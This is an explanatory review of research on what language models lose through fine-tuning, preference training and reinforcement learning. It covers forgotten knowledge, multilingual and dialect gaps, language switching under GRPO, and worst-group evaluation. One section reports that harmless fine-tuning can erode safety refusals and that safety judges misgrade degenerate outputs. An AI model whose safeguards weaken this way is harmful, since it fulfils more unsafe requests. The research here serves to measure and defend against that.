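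The clearest evidence of lost facts comes from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, because Harmon and colleagues tested it and its predecessor as base models with the same kind of prompt. After continued pretraining on mathematics, the model lost 20.0% of the Liberal Arts items and gained 1.6%. Its predecessor had known 74.2% by the guessing formula, so more than a quarter of that knowledge no longer showed up in the test, a loss too large to be explained by luck.

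### Larger models and merged models

Larger models generally forgot less. From 3B to 32B, total forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% to 6.7% in Qwen2.5 and from 13.0% to 8.4% in Qwen2.5-Coder. The 3B Qwen2.5 model also knew less to begin with, so the gap in relative terms was wider. It lost 17% of what it knew, while the 32B model lost 9%.

Some of this advantage may come from the flawed correction, because a larger model guesses less often. If all guesses were random and all questions had four options, the excess would shrink from 4.7 points in the smaller of these two Qwen2.5 models to 3.8 in the larger. That 0.9-point drop is about half of the observed difference. The trend also did not hold everywhere. Forgetting in Knowledge rose from 6.8% at 3B to 23.4% at 14B, then fell to 15.3% at 32B, and forgetting after continued pretraining on code did not decline steadily with size.

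Developers sometimes try to undo forgetting by merging, which means averaging the weights of the models from before and after training. Harmon and colleagues found that this worked only where training had barely changed the weights. Training changed OpenThinker 7B's weights by 1.8% of their original size, and the better of two merged models lost 3.6% of the items relative to the instruction-tuned starting model and gained 4.6%. For OpenThinker3 7B the change was about 20%, and the merged models lost between 26% and 34% of the items and repeated words and phrases without reaching an answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B the change was 87%, and merging again did more harm than good. Harmon and colleagues merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier successes often involved eight or more.

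### Why other studies report severe forgetting

Most experiments on continual learning report far more forgetting than Harmon and colleagues found. They rate the forgetting in most of the language-model studies they survey as high, but their labels exaggerate the contrast. For example, Luo and colleagues reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, which Harmon and colleagues rate as high, yet in their own results they put the line between low and moderate forgetting at 10%.

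The training differs more. Continual-learning experiments often move from one narrow task to the next without repeating old material, while developers of general models mix many subjects. Developers also choose which models to release and have good reason to discard a run that visibly damaged the model.

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, showed how much sequential training can matter. They trained Janus-Pro-7B, which handles text and also generates images, using small additional weight matrices called LoRA adapters. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A first run on Welsh text cut perplexity on unseen Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6 without detectably harming untrained abilities. A second run, on anime images, raised Welsh perplexity to 4,634 and perplexity on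 general English text to 17 times its original level. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, falling from 47.7% to 47.2%.

A third run, on medical texts, brought English perplexity back below its original level, but Welsh perplexity only returned to its starting value of 40.8. The image training had not constrained the model's text output, and when Colasurdo and colleagues added a constraint, the damage to untrained abilities disappeared. Their experiment covers one unusual model, mostly with a single training run per setting, but it shows that a second update can do damage even when the first was safe, and that a collapsed ability can return.

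### Erased or only harder to elicit

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that F does not distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is only harder to elicit. When they gave code-trained base models a bare chat prompt instead of worked examples, measured forgetting rose sharply because the models embedded their answers in code. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt, so a different prompt can restore an ability that seemed lost.

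Another test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the old answers come back. Zhang, Cao and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They fine-tuned the model on instructions for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then trained copies from different stages on ordinary web text resembling the pretraining data, using about as much text as one epoch of instructions. They meant this to restore the model's familiarity with plain text without teaching it new facts.

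Copies from the early epochs regained or exceeded the base model's scores on MMLU and ARC, a second multiple-choice test. Zhang and colleagues call this recoverable loss pseudo-forgetting. Scores no longer recovered fully after about four epochs for the 7B model and two for the 13B model, which they call actual forgetting. The larger model lost knowledge sooner, contrary to the general trend in Harmon and colleagues' data, but two models are too few to establish a rule. The differences are also small, with all the 7B model's MMLU scores within about six points of each other.

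Researchers can control exactly what a model learns by training it on invented facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

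To test whether the model still held the old facts, they retrained it on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from what the model already knew. Retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100% when applied after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when applied at the end. The model had kept the facts but stopped using them to answer questions. Freezing the lowest layers of the network during the new training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods reached 22%.

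Hidden facts can even return without retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues observed this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), using two sets of invented biographies, A and B. When the answers in the new training data resembled only set B's, recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly eroded. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start, without a collapse or a recovery.

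Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a small mathematical model. Each fact has an internal code made up of a part that all facts share and a part of its own, with α as the weight of the shared part. During training on new facts, the internal state of every old fact moves at approximately the same rate:

−α × (average error on the new facts)

If the new answers are all of one kind, the errors point in a common direction and all the old facts shift together towards those answers. The old facts stay distinct but produce the wrong output. Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalisation layer, which keeps the size of the internal state constant, causes training to reverse the shift. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting erosion. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the trained network, the collapse disappeared.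 In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored old facts.

These experiments show that an early, sudden drop is often reversible, but they don't show how much of the forgetting in the thirty open models can be reversed. Harmon and colleagues did not retrain those models to find out. If knowledge is only hidden, a developer could often restore it with little effort. Whether it is hidden or erased matters little to a user who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer.

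### Problems solved halfway through training

Harmon and colleagues' method compares only the first and last versions of a model, so it records no change when the base model fails a problem, a checkpoint (a version saved during training) solves it, and the final model fails it again. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such losses temporal forgetting. According to Harmon and colleagues, Li's team found it after both SFT and reinforcement learning, in models of various sizes. To counter it, Li's team keeps several recent checkpoints and takes answers from each in turn.

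Testing each checkpoint only once would overstate this kind of forgetting. If a model has a constant 30% chance of solving a problem and is tested once at each of eight checkpoints, there is a 64% chance that it fails at the last one after succeeding at least once earlier, even though its ability never changed. Taking answers from several checkpoints can still be useful if they tend to solve different problems, but it requires storing and running several models.

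## Legal and medical fine-tuning that left the headline benchmarks unchanged

Most questions in Harmon and colleagues' tests have one short, correct answer. A company that adapts a model to a profession also needs it to handle other languages, long conversations, vague requests and citations. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) checked whether models got worse at these tasks after further training on legal or medical material. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval (which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions), but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

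The legal training did not obviously improve legal reasoning either. The same model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by between −0.8% and +0.1%, depending on the training method. Thede and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may measure only part of what such training is meant to improve.

Several team members work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, and the legal training data come from real industrial use. The team started from seven models that Alibaba (Qwen), Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma) had already trained to follow instructions, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Each model went through instruction fine-tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. Half of the instruction examples and 40% of the preference pairs came from law or medicine, and the rest were general.

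Thede and colleagues then compared each model with its starting version on about 14,500 items from 28 benchmarks. They sorted the results into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, reasoning, other languages), what it does by default (when it refuses, how much it covers, how long its answers are) and how it carries out instructions (output formats, tools, multi-turn conversations, citations). They published the tests but not the trained models or the training data, so others can run the tests on their own models but cannot repeat the training.

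### Percentages of the starting score

The figures above are relative deviations:

relative deviation = (score after − score before) / score before

A four-point fall is a deviation of −5% for a model that starts at 80 points and −10% for one that starts at 40. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable. It can also inflate gains for models with low starting scores. The smallest Gemma model improved by 350% on a medical test of cause and correlation, which is possible only because it started at 22% or below.

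Qwen 3 Next's gains on the two headline benchmarks are too small to be meaningful. Thede and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, so a rise of 0.4% is at most four more correct answers. The multilingual tests also contain 1,000 questions, and if the model answered at least 70% of them correctly before fine-tuning, it answered more than a hundred fewer correctly afterwards.

An average over all 19 measures in the full profile would have concealed this. If one measure falls by 16.4% and the other 18 stay the same, the average falls by 0.9%. Thede and colleagues' scale ranges from "none", for any change above −1%, to "catastrophic", for any change below −20%, so a 0.9% fall counts as no forgetting. A few small gains on other measures would cancel it entirely.

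Thede and colleagues compared such flat averages with the separate groups and found models with almost no average change that had lost a good deal in robustness, default behaviour or consistency across a conversation. They also report a statistically significant difference between the averages and the groups, but the size of the individual losses is better evidence, because an average differs from its parts whenever the parts differ from each other. Each of the 19 measures is itself an average, within which lost and gained answers cancel, as they did in Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT models.

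### Losses in three model families

The table gives relative deviations in percent after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the models of each family.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | little change | −4.3 | −11.3 |
| Multilingual robustness | marked loss | −29.4 | little change |
| Attempts at underspecified tasks | little change | −17.5 | −54.9 |
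| Coverage of the expected content | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Verbosity | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

The multilingual loss is the most convincing because it was measured on school mathematics in ten languages and reading comprehension in six, where the questions have right answers. Qwen's result is especially informative because its English knowledge scores hardly changed. The cause is unclear, and the score pools languages from German to Telugu, so it doesn't show which speakers were most affected.

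The largest figure in the table, −54.9% for Gemma, is the hardest to interpret. The test uses long passages that normally end with a question about some detail. Thede and colleagues removed the question by cutting the last 100 tokens, then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the tested model attempted an answer or refused. They say the model should recognise that something is missing and respond appropriately, without inventing an answer or refusing. But the score only counts attempts, so a tuned model that stops guessing at the missing question would score lower, even though many users would consider that an improvement.

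Consistency across a conversation fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a model's second answer still followed the instructions from the first turn. Across all the training runs, this measure tended to fall together with verbosity and formatting. Thede and colleagues attribute that to a shared shift in response style, so part of the drop may come from GPT-4o-mini giving terser answers lower scores.

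Larger models did not consistently forget less, except in citing the right sources. Harmon and colleagues found an advantage for larger models, but mostly within a single family, whereas the size groups here mix families. The differences between families are also uncertain, because each family contributes only two or three models and their developers had already trained them in different, undisclosed ways.

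### When brevity is a loss

Shorter answers with fewer bullet points could be seen as a change of style, and a busy lawyer might well prefer them. Thede and colleagues call such changes drift and leave it to the user to decide whether they are harmful. Their formatting measure counts bullets, tables and emojis, and a drop in these is hard to describe as forgetting.

The objection fails when a shorter answer leaves out something the reader needed. To test for this, the coverage measure uses a program to split a reference answer into single claims, and the judge checks which of them the model's answer supports. Llama's verbosity fell by 35.8% and its coverage by 14.1%, while Gemma's fell by 39.3% and 18.5%, respectively. Much of the text these models dropped was evidently unnecessary, but some of it was part of the answer.

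The objection does weaken the overall figures for instruction fine-tuning. If all 19 measures count equally, losses in verbosity, formatting and underspecified tasks alone lower Gemma's average by 7.4 points and Llama's by 5.0. There is no agreement on which direction of change is better for any of these three measures, so much of the average "forgetting" may be a change that some customers want.

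### Instruction fine-tuning against DPO

DPO did much less damage than instruction fine-tuning in both fields. In the main experiments, however, the two methods used different data, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was five times as high for instruction fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same amount of data, the same share of specialist material and the same learning rate. Average forgetting with DPO was 2.71%, close to the 2.43% of the original runs, against 12.66% with instruction fine-tuning. (The appendix describes the last figure as the upper end of a range, so the gap may be narrower for some models.)

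A failure to learn, which would also prevent forgetting, doesn't explain the main results. On LegalBench, the seven models gained an average of 4.3% from DPO and 2.3% from instruction fine-tuning. The medical results are mixed. Instruction fine-tuning did better than DPO for all seven models on the test of cause and correlation. In blind comparisons of answers to patients' questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the DPO models to their starting versions 69% to 89% of the time, but the instruction-tuned models only 9% to 42% of the time. By its judgments, medical instruction fine-tuning made all seven models' answers worse. The comparison favours DPO because its training data included preferences about this kind of advice, and the judge may also have favoured longer answers.

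DPO could also repair some of the damage when it followed instruction fine-tuning. Llama's deficit in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage rose from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues caution that such recoveries may be superficial, since a model can regain its score by padding its answers. DPO also caused losses, including a drop of about 9% in multilingual robustness.

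DPO probably changes the model less because it uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Instruction fine-tuning has no reference model and trains the model towards the example answers, however unlikely it was to produce them before.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In a preliminary test, Thede and colleagues also trained three mid-sized models on legal material with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Average forgetting was about 4%, much closer to the result for DPO than to that for instruction fine-tuning, although Llama lost more in instruction following and output format.

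Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under reinforcement learning (GRPO) and SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Because more aggressive training increases forgetting under any method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and retaining old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

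Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it currently produces. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Training that only rewards success can remove the failures and keep the two methods in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9. SFT on demonstrations that use only the rarer method also makes the model succeed every time, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that on-policy training converges to the successful model closest to the starting one.

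They also found that the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting of old ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. (The proof uses the divergence in one direction and this finding uses the reverse, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the image experiment.) In the image experiment, they also calculated the training labels that would minimise the divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training data matter more than the algorithm.

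One of their results seems to conflict with *CapTrack*. SimPO, a preference method that learns from a fixed set of answers as DPO does, forgot about as much as SFT, whereas DPO forgot little. But SimPO has no reference model to keep it near its starting point, so both results are consistent with the idea that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from that point.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They used Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and counted safe behaviour among the old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings, so the penalty does not explain the advantage. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but forgetting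 fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

The poor result with the old answers is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. Correct answers sampled from the starting model have exactly the 75-to-25 proportions of the example above, so training on them should change the model as little as possible. In practice, a model can overfit a limited set of answers, and a high learning rate may make this worse. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate, SFT caused less forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same score on the new task.

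Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the learning rate matters more than which model writes the training answers. They trained small models to imitate larger ones, with either the small or the large model writing the answers and everything else equal. At the lower learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. With one of the two imitation objectives they tried, the small models did almost as well on the new tasks at the lower rate as at the higher one.

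Piskorz and colleagues did not directly compare SFT with reinforcement learning. In their work, the larger model supplies a full set of target probabilities for every token, which is far more informative than a verdict of right or wrong and may be why a low learning rate was enough. The learning rate also can't easily explain the gap that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because they compared each method at its best settings. But the results from Piskorz and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that training a model on its own answers is enough to protect old abilities. The advantage of reinforcement learning appears in controlled experiments on fairly small models, but Harmon and colleagues found no consistent sign of it among released models.

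### General data, merging and LoRA

To test whether specialist data caused the losses in *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues trained the mid-sized models on an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3. General training preserved more coverage and robustness to rephrased questions, but it caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning and further weakened refusals of unsafe requests. Removing the general examples from the legal training data also helped some capabilities and hurt others.

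So the legal content was probably not the main cause. Harmon and colleagues' results suggested that the narrowness of the data mattered more, but the effect may be milder for law than for code or mathematics, since legal answers are ordinary prose.

Merging gave a more predictable result. As Thede and colleagues gave the tuned model more weight in the merge, the merged model did better on legal tasks but forgot more. None of the four merging methods they tried avoided this trade-off.

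With LoRA, larger adapters or a higher learning rate also improved legal performance but increased forgetting. The most promising combination was merging the model after instruction fine-tuning and then applying DPO, which recovered some of the legal performance and kept some of the stability.

The detailed merging tests used Llama 3.1 8B, whose LegalBench score had risen by 9.6% with instruction fine-tuning, so there was a gain to protect. Qwen 3 Next had no such gain, and a developer who trusts the benchmark might do best to keep the original version of a model like that.

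### Lost refusals and unreliable safety judges

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even if the user intends no harm. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that they are deploying a less safe model.

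*CapTrack* tested refusals on 200 unsafe requests. After DPO on legal data, refusals fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models. The Qwen drop is about two requests per model, which is too few to mean much. The Llama drop is more serious. If a model refused 95% of unsafe requests before training, a relative fall of 7.1% would bring that to about 88%, and the share it fulfils would more than double, from 5% to nearly 12%. Low average forgetting therefore does not show that DPO is safe. Its objective rewards only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so even a preferred refusal can become less likely.

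Such results depend on how accurately the judge labels the answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts, and used the Llama Guard 3 model to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. After training on ARC, where every correct answer is a single letter, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

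Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had overfitted to the multiple-choice format. The smaller Qwen model often replied to a dangerous request with only a letter. Such a reply can't help anyone cause harm, but Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and this appeared in the safety score as a loss of safety.

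Safety was hard to measure even when the answers were coherent. A second judge recorded whether a model complied with a request, regardless of whether the content was harmful. As the smallest Llama model was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness fell but its compliance rose. Results could also depend on the choice of prompts, since Llama 3.1 8B, after training on school mathematics, was safer than its starting version on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

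Fine-tuning on harmless data did not always reduce safety in these experiments. Harmfulness typically rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. The smaller Qwen model's harmfulness rate started unusually high, at 27%, and ended at 8% after training on school mathematics.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA update after training to preserve the model's earlier safety training. On school mathematics, ordinary LoRA brought Llama 3.1 8B to 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. Another version reduced harmful answers to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. With the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety on mathematics but worsened both on science questions, so it needs testing on each model and task.

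The problem with judges also affects *CapTrack*. Thede and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini because it agreed well with stronger judges, but they checked this on answers from an unmodified Llama model, which were presumably coherent. When they later recalculated the deviations with several judges, the results typically varied by only 1.1 points. This makes the choice of judge less worrying, but judges that agree can still misjudge the same strange answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's answers alongside its safety score, because if perplexity is unusually high, the judge may have been grading nonsense.

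## Dialects, languages and countries: who loses when the average improves

*CapTrack*'s pooled multilingual score could not show which speakers lost most, because that requires a separate score for each group. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, scored groups separately for nine open-weight models with 7 billion parameters. They followed two base models through "alignment", by which they mean SFT and preference optimisation. Llama 2 led to Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO, and Mistral led to Starling and Zephyr. For all but Llama 2 Chat, they could also test the version after SFT, so they could tell which stage caused a change. The models date from 2023, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current ones.

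### English dialects: unequal gains

The dialect test uses transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. One player gives hints about a secret word without saying certain forbidden words. Ryan and colleagues kept the games the players won, cut each transcript just before the correct guess, and asked the model to guess the word.

Before alignment, the Llama base model guessed about 5% of the words and the Mistral base model about 8%, with differences of only about 1 point between dialects. After alignment the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during SFT, as these gains over the Mistral base model show (in percentage points):

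| Model after SFT | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (later Starling) | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Preference optimisation changed much less. It significantly improved Zephyr's results for American speakers, and its effects on Starling were not significant.

No group lost anything here, so this is not forgetting. Indian speakers were better off with either tuned model than with the base model. The small gap at the start is weak evidence that the base model handled the dialects equally well, because it failed at more than 90% of the games, which left almost no room for a larger gap. SFT may have revealed an existing weakness with Indian and Nigerian English. The transcripts for the three dialects also record different conversations, so some of the gap may come from the topics, such as Steve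 Jobs in one of the American games.

Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, rose more for Indian English (7.4 points) than for American (4.0) or Nigerian (2.4). But the unequal gains in the Mistral models still matter to a developer who advertises the average improvement, because Indian users would get much less than the average.

### Four ways to summarise the same groups

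Whether an update looks good can depend on how the evaluator combines the groups. In this invented test, three groups supply 1,000 items between them:

| Group | Items | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 560 (70%) | 608 (76%) |
| B | 150 | 90 (60%) | 93 (62%) |
| C | 50 | 30 (60%) | 26 (52%) |

The usual average weights each group by its number of items, so group A has 80% of the weight. Equal weighting averages the three group scores. The worst-group score is the lowest of the three, and the gap is the highest score minus the lowest.

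| Measure | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by items | 68.0% | 72.7% | +4.7 |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 |
| Worst-group score | 60% | 52% | −8 |
| Gap between best and worst group | 10 points | 24 points | +14 |

The update could look like a clear improvement, no change or a serious loss. Weighting the groups equally gives each item in group C 16 times the weight of an item in group A, so it isn't neutral. That weighting makes sense if the groups matter equally and the test happens to contain few items from C.

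The gap is the easiest of the four to misread. Group B improved by 2 points, but the gap between it and group A grew from 10 points to 14. A gap can also shrink because the best group got worse, even if no other group improved. Only a group's own score before and after the update shows whether that group lost anything.

### Languages that gained, and Bengali

Ryan and colleagues tested the effect of alignment in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, alignment significantly improved performance in most languages and significantly reduced it in none. On TyDiQA, where the model has to extract an answer from a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

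All four chat models, including those that did well in other languages, scored lower than their base models in Bengali on TyDiQA, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu 2 and 0.8% for Starling. Tülu 2 gained in six of the nine languages, so an average over all nine would have hidden its loss in Bengali.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu 2's data was not in English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. Most of the non-English text came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Only 71 of roughly 1.3 million messages were in Bengali. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English and contained no Bengali. The explanation is plausible, but Ryan and colleagues worked with finished models and could not test it by adding Bengali to the training data.

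### Opinions closer to American ones

Ryan pointed out in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that a model can understand a question perfectly and still answer it from a Western point of view. To measure this, he and his colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. For example, 86% of Jordanians and 69% of Nigerians said drinking alcohol was morally unacceptable, compared with 16% of Americans. The researchers compared the share of people in each country who chose each answer with the probability the model gave that answer. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1.

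The Llama 2 base model was 0.3 points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The same gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model had been 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but the chat model was 3.5 points closer to the United States. The other models showed similar trends, though agreement with Germany and Australia did not fall significantly relative to agreement with the United States. These figures are differences, so they don't show whether agreement with Nigerians fell or only rose less than agreement with Americans.

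A reward model's preferences do not necessarily carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. Starling's own answers did not follow this ranking and stayed close to those of the other Mistral models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in its preference training.

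A Jordanian user might not mind an American default if the model could take a Jordanian perspective on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability, called steerability, in GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They trained copies of each model to favour one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism over collectivism. The copies soon chose that side by default. With further training they also became worse at choosing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Training them only to identify the two sides restored much of their steerability. The original training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained towards many goals, so the experiment shows that steerability can be lost this way but not how often it happens.

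### Higher rewards and a switch to English

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers to questions in a language but also make it stop writing in that language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this cross-lingual collapse. The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems they had translated into five languages. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

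Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9% during training. The share of English words in its solutions also rose, from 16% to 97%, while the Ukrainian share fell to 0.3%. (The paper gives two starting values for Ukrainian, 82.9% and 97.9%, but only the first fits the English figure.) The model switched languages between about training steps 100 and 250, just as its accuracy jumped.

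The model could already solve 80% of the same problems when they were posed in English. Sampled solutions in English succeeded more often, so GRPO reinforced the switch to English along with correct reasoning.

The table shows the share of words in the language of the problem after training, with the gain in accuracy in brackets.

| Language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
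| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining data were mainly English, collapsed in all five languages, and a 7-billion-parameter version did the same in the two languages tested. The paper concludes that less-used languages suffer most, but Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai, so the language alone doesn't predict a collapse. Harder problems can also trigger a collapse. Qwen kept to Korean on GSM8K, but when the researchers added more difficult problems to the training, its share of Korean words fell to 14.5%.

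The switch helps users who only want the final number, but not a Ukrainian pupil who wants to follow the solution. The accuracy score reflects only the benefit. The word counts don't show whether the model can no longer reason in Ukrainian or still can but tends not to.

Developers can prevent the collapse, but they lose some of the accuracy gain. Adding a reward for Ukrainian words, or discarding mostly English solutions during training, kept the Ukrainian share at 82% to 88%. Accuracy then reached 62% to 64%, which keeps about half of the original gain or slightly more. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai with little change of language, which suggests that the trade-off is not always so large.

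In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop in scores in a much larger experiment, with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for reasoning in a chosen language. Models trained with the bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language did so 95% of the time. They scored on average 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model, than models that learned to reason in English, and the differences were larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

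In the same experiment, training on Swahili puzzles with English reasoning raised scores on unfamiliar puzzles in all 14 languages tested, by 6 to 8 points when averaged over the nine models. But in the Qwen3 models that were already post-trained, training in Swahili or Telugu severely damaged performance on tasks containing a lot of English text. Performance held up in the training language and fell mainly in the others.

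Those Qwen3 models also lost much of their ability in difficult mathematics. For the 4-billion-parameter version, accuracy in the training language rose by 1.0 point on easy problems but fell by 15.7 points on hard ones, and by 20.7 points on hard ones in the other languages. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the damage. Dobler and colleagues used no KL penalty, which might have limited the losses. They also ran each setting only once, but the drop on hard problems is unlikely to be due to chance, because each figure averages 11 training runs and all three model sizes lost at least 12 points.

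### Groups that nobody has labelled

The practice of checking groups separately owes much to work on image recognition. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird over land. A network could therefore do well by relying on the background. The network they trained classified 97.3% of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

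In a second task, recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. A stronger penalty on large weights raised the average to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 37.8%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the model that was worse for that group. Sagawa and colleagues then trained the network to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, and stopped the training early. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, while the average fell to 91.8%.

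This remedy requires a group label for every training example, and often nobody has recorded the relevant groups. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes the problem in medicine. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and a model may fail on one of them while its score for the whole label looks good. The paper reports differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It found them by adding finer labels, searching the errors for patterns, and using an algorithm to group similar images.

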